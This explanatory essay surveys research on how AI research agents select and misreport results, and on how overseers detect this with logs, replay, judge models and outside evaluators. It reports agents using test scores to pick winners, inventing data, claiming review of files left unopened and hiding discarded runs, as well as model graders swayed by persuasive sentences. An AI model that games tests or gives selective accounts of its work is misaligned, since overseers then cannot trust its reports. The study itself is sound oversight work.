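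Luo and colleagues invented a task that the systems could not have seen in training, in which they had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. For each system, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. Each set of five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system has a step that chooses which candidate to take forward, and Luo and colleagues ran this step ten times per project on both the original and the reversed scores.

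| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used test scores to choose between candidates, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. A system that ignored the scores would have made the same choices both times. The use of test scores is partly a design fault, because the selection step receives the test results. A developer could fix this by withholding the results until the choice is final.

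The experiment shows how the systems choose, but not how much their choices inflate the results they report. The test set had 10,000 examples, so chance moves an accuracy score by about half a percentage point. Choosing the best of five equally good candidates would inflate the reported score by at most about 0.6 points. With a test set of 100 examples, the same choice could add nearly six points.

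The systems also selected their data. When Luo and colleagues showed The AI Scientist v2 the best previous score on each of 20 datasets, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it didn't see those scores. In another experiment, they flipped some of the labels, so no valid method should have scored above 70% or 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs. It had sometimes used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

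### The paper alone, or the paper with its logs

Luo and colleagues then built a detector by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash instructions for finding each fault. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The detector judged each project twice, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, the generated code and the logs of each step of the work.

| Fault | Paper alone: hits / false alarms | Likelihood ratio of a warning | With logs and code: hits / false alarms | Likelihood ratio of a warning |
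|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best test result after the fact | 32% / 25% | 1.3 | 67% / 27% | 2.5 |
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 67% / 52% | 1.3 | 87% / 42% | 2.1 |
| Training on test data | 47% / 56% | 0.8 | 83% / 22% | 3.8 |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% / 44% | 1.0 | 76% / 29% | 2.6 |

The detector's accuracy at spotting selection of the best test result rose from 53.5% with the paper alone, barely better than guessing, to 70% with the logs and code. The whole gain came from catching more real cases, since false alarms stayed about the same. If one project in five had this fault, 24% of the detector's warnings would be right with the paper alone and 38% with the logs and code.

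A better model might not detect selective reporting much better from the paper alone, because an agent that ran one experiment can write exactly the same paper as an agent that ran twenty and reported the best. Similarly, someone who sees six heads can't tell how many times the sender flipped the coin. The logs show how many experiments the agent ran, so when the detector had them and still missed a third of the cases, the problem was probably with the detector.

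Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 research agents and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but execution logs or the random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly for only 38%.

### Later audits

A newer detector did considerably better, although on a wider range of faults. For *RIDAR* (2026), Siow, Xin and colleagues had 17 AI researchers mark research-integrity violations in the logs of 60 agent projects. One model in their system reads the log segment by segment and proposes violations, and a second model checks each proposal and looks for anything the first missed. Their published figures imply a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of about 7% for detecting whether a project contained a given type of violation, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly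 13.

Reading the whole log seems to matter. When Siow and colleagues removed the model that reads every segment, the remaining checking model found 23% of the violations. Agents often skip material when nothing forces them to read it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review sets of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. An agent that audited a log this way would be working from a selected sample of it.

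How the logs are organised may also matter. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), auditing agents checked 50 claims from each of three research systems and were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's structured records than with the other two systems' files. The claims differed between systems, though, so DiscoveryAgent's may have been easier to check.

Siow and colleagues applied their detector to 300 further projects and found 3,964 violations, with at least one in every project but one. Misreported work and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of the violations. The others included invented citations and use of forbidden test files, which the researchers had deliberately left within the agents' reach, so a project with a violation did not necessarily report selectively.

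They also gave agents feedback during the runs. In 60 matched pairs of runs, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. The same model gave the feedback and proposed violations for the final count, so agents may have fixed mainly the problems that this model notices.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined individual numbers using a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 agent-written papers had passed a language model's integrity check. About four in five of the unsupported numbers in their hand-labelled sample did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for the reported value would accept 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

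Their own program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching result. People judged that it had correctly traced 78 of 85 numbers it certified. It certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a missing certificate is poor evidence of an error. A certificate doesn't rule out selection either. If an agent reports the best of twenty runs and labels it correctly, the number will still be traceable to its source.

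Rerunning the code has the same weakness. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the code for every draft by an autonomous research agent and reproduced the numbers. Yet one abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Another presented an improvement as a finding even though planned control tests with scrambled data produced changes just as large. Before seeing the data, the agent had written a rule for qualifying such a result, but it didn't apply the rule. The reviewer could identify these omissions because there was a plan to compare with the draft. The agents corrected both drafts, but nobody reviewed the final versions.

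### Replaying the agent

Logs and plans help a reader find out what an agent did. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, instead measure how much its choice of analysis depends on the results. This is hard to do with human researchers, who can't forget the data and start again, but an agent can be reset. The method has five steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, its code and a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no effect).
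2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, often a tenth of the full size.
3. The researcher runs the agent's saved code on each subsample and sorts the subsamples into two groups. In the favourable group, the p-value is at least as small as the original one.
4. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original prompt and one subsample each, and choose their own analyses. After committing to an analysis, each copy judges whether it matches the original.
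5. The researcher compares how often the copies chose the original analysis in the two groups and adjusts the p-value.

If p is the original p-value, a is the share of copies that choose the same analysis on favourable subsamples, and b is the share that do so on the others, the adjustment is

corrected p = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

If there is no effect and the analysis is sound, a fraction p of all datasets will look this good. The formula estimates the fraction that look this good among the datasets on which the agent would choose this analysis. If the results don't influence the choice, a equals b and the p-value stays the same. If the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis when it looks favourable, a small p-value roughly doubles.

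Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage and employment in fast-food restaurants. They asked GPT-6 Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. It reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with p = 0.025. Copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.043. After allowing for the limited number of replays, the upper bound was 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

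An agent's own account of its choices is a poor substitute for this measurement. In the data on immigration and social policy, Luna tried six outcomes and chose one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". Luna had described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". In replays, Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was at least as favourable as the original.

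### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues measured false findings by simulating trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%.

In simulated trials, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98.0% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. With data from three real studies and a treatment that could not have had any effect, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. Each rate comes from only about 100 datasets. Part of the fall in the simulated trials comes from a cautious rule that counts a finding as not significant if none of the copies chooses the original analysis again, which happened in 19 of 99 cases.

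Most of the analyses would have been sound if they had been planned in advance. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the code Luna had chosen on new data with no real effect, it produced false findings only 4.1–5.9% of the time. A reviewer who checked only the statistical method would have found little wrong.

The agents often tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but inconsistently. Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all of their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests by their own count, while Luna adjusted only 58%. The headline p-value was never the adjusted one, and the opening of the report gave the adjusted figure for only 7–25% of significant findings, depending on the agent, so a busy reader could easily miss it.

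Even a prominent adjustment of this kind can be wrong, because the agent counts only the tests it ran. In the minimum-wage study, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while replay raised it only to 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194. The tests it tries depend on the data it sees, so no single count describes its search.

Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 again drifted towards their assigned beliefs, but agents running on Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did not. Luna still reported significant findings in nearly every dataset that contained no effects. Agents can apparently become less responsive to an assigned opinion while still favouring significant results.

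### What replay assumes and costs

Replay works only if the agent's code is correct and the agent accurately describes its analysis, an assumption that Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". This is a substantial assumption, given how often the audits found misreporting. A stronger model can check the descriptions, as one did in the minimum-wage study.

The agent must also choose the same analysis often enough for the researcher to measure the rate. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis every time. And the correction learned from small subsamples must be large enough for the full dataset. If the agent selects more strongly when it has more data, the corrected p-value will still be too small, and extra replays won't help.

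The people or groups in the data must be independent of one another, which rules out ordinary time series. The prompt must also stay fixed. If a user dislikes the first result and asks for another approach, replay can't correct for her decision.

Running the agent again uses the most resources. The simulations used up to 640 replays per finding, and the minimum-wage study used 3,000. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running the chosen code.

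Replay also misses some real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues added an effect that a planned test detected 79% of the time, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time. For a larger effect, the rates were 99% for the planned test and 88% for the corrected one.

A simpler remedy is to split the data. The agent explores one half, and the researcher then tests the agent's chosen analysis once on the other half. For the same two effects, a planned test on half of the data would succeed about 50% and 86% of the time, which is close to replay's performance. In practice splitting would do somewhat worse, because an agent that explores only half of the data will pick the wrong outcome more often. The data must also be split before the agent starts, whereas replay can correct an analysis that has already used all the data.

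### Matching the remedy to the selection

The remedies reveal different kinds of selection, so passing one check says little about the others.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the submitted code | Results that the code doesn't produce | Analyses left out of the submission |
| Tracing numbers to their source | Numbers taken from the wrong run or measure | The best of many runs, correctly labelled |
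| Reading full logs and code | Runs and analyses that the agent discarded | Work outside the logs, and analyses the agent would have chosen with other data |
| Comparing the report with a plan (preregistration) | Omitted conditions, switched outcomes and ignored rules | Choices made after seeing the data but before writing the plan |
| Replaying the agent | Dependence of the chosen analysis on its result | Choices by the user, and analyses too rare to measure |
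| Testing on data the agent hasn't seen | Findings that came from searching the original data | Distortions that the old and new data share |

Logs are the best remedy for the reruns in Epoch AI's test, because the discarded runs were in the transcripts. They are less useful when an agent notices in the data that one group shows a large difference and runs a single analysis on that group. The log then contains no discarded analysis, but replay can detect that the agent would have chosen a different group if the data had been different.

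A plan prevents selective reporting only if the agent writes it before seeing the results and then follows it. In the minimum-wage study, nearly all the agents began by inspecting the data, so a plan written partway through could already reflect what they saw. Agents can also ignore their plans, as several did in the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. Even then, a reader who has a copy of the plan can apply the original rule.

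None of these remedies can undo a selection effect in the original data. If an agent receives only the hospital's 1,900 patients, disease A can appear to protect against B in every replay, even if the agent's logs are complete and its plan predates the analysis. The same pattern would appear in another sample of patients from the same hospital.

The user can also select between whole projects. Someone could run an agent ten times, keep the one session with an exciting result, and submit its complete and accurate log. To detect this, a journal would need a record of all ten sessions, for example from a registry that requires an entry before each session starts.

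## How far can an overseer rely on a model's judgement of selected evidence?

An overseer is a person or model whose job is to decide whether other work is sound. The party under review often supplies the evidence, such as a company's own test scores or one side's brief in a legal dispute, and can choose what to leave out. For example, someone might run a research agent ten times and submit only the most exciting session. If the overseer asks a language model for a verdict, the verdict can be wrong because the model judges badly or because the evidence leaves out something the model needed.

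### The best of ten scores

Suppose a developer builds ten equally good versions of a system, each with a true score of 70, and tests each version once with a standard error of two points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 73.1, or 1.54 standard errors too high. If the developer shows only that score, a judge may assume it came from the only test and allow the usual 95% margin of 3.9 points either way. That range will include the true score only 78% of the time.

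Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A judge can't correct for it by always subtracting three points, because the right amount depends on the versions the developer didn't show.

| How the developer got the score | Average overstatement, in points |
|---|---|
| Tested one version | 0 |
| Best of three equally good versions | 1.7 |
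| Best of ten | 3.1 |
| Best of a hundred | 5.0 |
| Best of ten whose true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of two points | 2.2 |
| Best of ten equally good versions whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Best of ten, tested again on new questions | 0 |

When the versions' true scores vary, the winner's lead partly reflects a real difference, so less of it is luck. When every version answers the same questions, their errors are correlated. An easy set of questions then raises all the scores together and has little effect on which version wins.

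A model judge that receives only a score of 73 can't tell which row applies. It can ask how many versions the developer tested and how much the results varied, or ask for a new test of the winning version. The new test is simpler because its result will be right on average, however many versions the developer discarded.

### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

Public rankings of AI models select the best score in the same way. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. When the data were collected, the SWE-bench Verified ranking covered 173 models, and two tied for first place with 79.2%.

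Their method draws 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranks all the models again on those tasks. It then compares the new winner's score on the drawn tasks with the same model's score on all 500. It repeats this 5,000 times, averages the differences, and scales the average down because each draw is smaller than the full benchmark. The result estimates how much luck contributes to the top score. For SWE-bench Verified it was 0.9 points, and subtracting that lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%.

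That correction is small, but so are gains at the top. The highest score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed model came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading group because the benchmark can't reliably separate them. Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

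They checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A judge needs every model's result on every task to reach this estimate, and a user who pastes in the headline score doesn't provide them. Knowing how many models competed isn't enough. A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the best score among 173 equally good, independent models would overstate that model's quality by nearly five points. The estimate is much lower because the models differ in quality and attempt the same tasks.

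Even those results cover only the models on the leaderboard. If a developer privately tested ten versions and submitted only the best, the method can't account for the other nine.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a search of this kind. Developers often try many prompts or settings with the same model and report the one that scored highest on the examples used for the search. The paper's remedy, SIREN, starts from a fixed shortlist of candidates and a separate pool of test items. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and scores the candidates on the other, so luck in the first part doesn't inflate the score from the second. In experiments with eleven open models, using SIREN could change the conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt.

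In the main experiments, however, SIREN's figure is close to the shortlist's average rather than the score of the best prompt, because a candidate that scores 80% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 70%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity they estimate can differ from the performance of the prompt a developer would use. SIREN also depends on the developer to supply the whole shortlist.

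### Judges who hear an advocate

Two studies have measured how easily a party can sway a model judge, but neither varied which facts the judge saw. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 legal appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was clearly wrong. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups (models with various reasoning settings) decided the cases.

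Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. The better advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A judge should respond to good arguments, so some persuadability is desirable. The lowest figure for the strongest advocate, 63%, came from GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, one of the smaller set-ups. Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge can look hard to persuade because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and decides partly at random, or by the order in which it reads the two sides. A low persuadability score therefore doesn't show that a judge is reliable.

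This study tests the quality of argument rather than the selection of facts. Every judge received the same summary of the facts and heard from both sides, so an advocate could not keep a fact from the judge, though it could overlook a legal point. In some trials, the advocates also received a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped a weak advocate that had missed an important point. This made little difference to how persuadable most of the judges were. The judges may have been responding to how well an advocate argued its points rather than to which points it raised, although a weak advocate might also have made poor use of the summary of arguments.

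Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested the effect of rhetoric alone on models' grading. They gave 14 models mathematical solutions containing deliberate errors and asked for a score from 0 to 5. They then added a persuasive sentence to the solutions, such as a claim that an expert had validated the answer or that the model had approved similar reasoning before. The errors were still visible, so the models had all the information they needed to find them by checking the mathematics.

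All 14 judges gave higher scores to some wrong answers after reading sentences meant to persuade them, by up to 8% on average. Larger models were not much more resistant, and prompts designed to counter the effect only partly reduced it. But much of the leniency was there without these sentences, so an overseer who removed them would still have a lenient judge. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the faulty solutions to one set of problems an average of 3.48 out of 5 with no added sentence, and 3.59 with the most effective one. Some of those marks may be fair credit for correct steps.

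The judges in both studies are now out of date. To test how current models handle selected evidence, a researcher could let each advocate choose which facts reach the judge, then compare the verdicts when the judge is told about this selection with the verdicts when it isn't.

An opponent would help against selected facts as well as weak arguments, because each side has a motive to supply what the other left out. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, one opposing argument could largely undo the effect of a one-sided set. But opponents can only supply facts they have. If a company holds the only records of its tests, a critic can ask how many it ran but can't produce the missing results.

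### Does a second model add anything?

A model judge may miss the same selection effects as the model whose work it checks. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports with a selection effect, then catches and corrects 60 of them before submission. If the overseer's model also catches 60% of such reports, but its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it will find 24 of the remaining 40. If it misses exactly the same reports as the agent, it will find none, because the agent has already corrected all the reports it would catch.

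Testing the second judge on all 100 reports would still give a hit rate of 60%. That figure would mislead the overseer because she only receives reports that have passed the agent's review, and her judge can't catch those. She would have to measure its hit rate on reports the agent had approved.

Some evidence suggests that models share weaknesses. Polzak and colleagues' models all failed the same 53 medical questions, and all 14 of Hwang and colleagues' judges could be persuaded. In Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment, most reports by agents with assigned beliefs passed another model's review. None of these studies measured how often a judge makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Even unrelated judges would fail many of the same questions, because some questions are hard.

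The argument for model judges is that an imperfect check can still help a person who has too much to read. Suppose an overseer can examine 50 of 1,000 agent-run projects, and 200 of the 1,000 report only their best result. If she picks at random, she will examine about 10 of those 200. If she picks from the projects flagged by Luo and colleagues' detector, she will examine about 12 of them when the detector is given only the papers, and about 19 when it is also given the logs and code. The detector is often wrong, but her reading corrects its false alarms.

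The overseer would be less safe if she accepted every project the detector didn't flag. With logs and code, the detector would leave 650 projects unflagged, and 66 of them, about 10%, would have the fault. That is half the original rate, which may be low enough for deciding what to read next but not for deciding which drug trial to trust.

A model doesn't get tired, but this helps only if it reads everything, and the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often didn't. An overseer can reduce both this problem and the risk of a shared blind spot by asking for something more specific than a verdict, such as a list of every run in the log, marked to show which ones appear in the report. The model then doesn't have to judge whether the report looks suspicious, and the overseer can check the list against the files.

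The argument for using a model as a judge is much stronger when it has full records of all the runs. Without them, even a model from another company, with different blind spots, couldn't count the discarded runs.

### Who decides what an evaluator sees

AI companies have recently begun to give outside evaluators more of their internal records. The terms of access are a selection mechanism, because they determine what the evaluators can see and how much of it they can publish. This selection affects anyone who relies on the evaluators' work, including a model that reads the published reports.

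Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. The report adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

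Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR reports that Anthropic had a broader right this time and could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

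Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was studying what had sped up Anthropic, so the evidence most relevant to its question was also the most likely to be redacted. METR had seen this evidence when it reached its conclusions, so the redactions don't imply that the evidence contradicted them. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't see it to judge between them.

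A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day, December 4, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

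An evaluator with access can also show what a true public statement left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording matches the central estimate but omits the uncertainty. A model that read only the public version could not know how close the estimate was to two.

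METR read the private version, along with other internal data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Useful criticism doesn't always require more access. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to a staff survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions, all of which a reader can assess from a good description of the survey. A model judge could reasonably attempt the same kind of criticism.

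OpenAI's arrangement limits the evaluators themselves more tightly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

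Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and it can also ask for redactions of non-public information. A model could help Transluce read the transcripts, but it couldn't show whether the evaluations OpenAI left out would have led to different conclusions.

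The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn only about models that OpenAI chose to release. If a company keeps some models back because they behave badly, the published results will make its models as a whole look better behaved than they are, just as the returning bombers had few holes around their engines because bombers hit there rarely returned. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee's evidence won't have this bias.

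The date of a test can have a similar effect. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and so could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in arguing that such evaluators are necessary, but the point about timing doesn't depend on its motives.

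Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are still no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Some of the current terms at least let readers see what was left out. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Readers can infer something from missing evidence only if they know it exists, as with a seller's missing certificate. A model judge that receives a list of omissions can name the missing evidence and lower its confidence.
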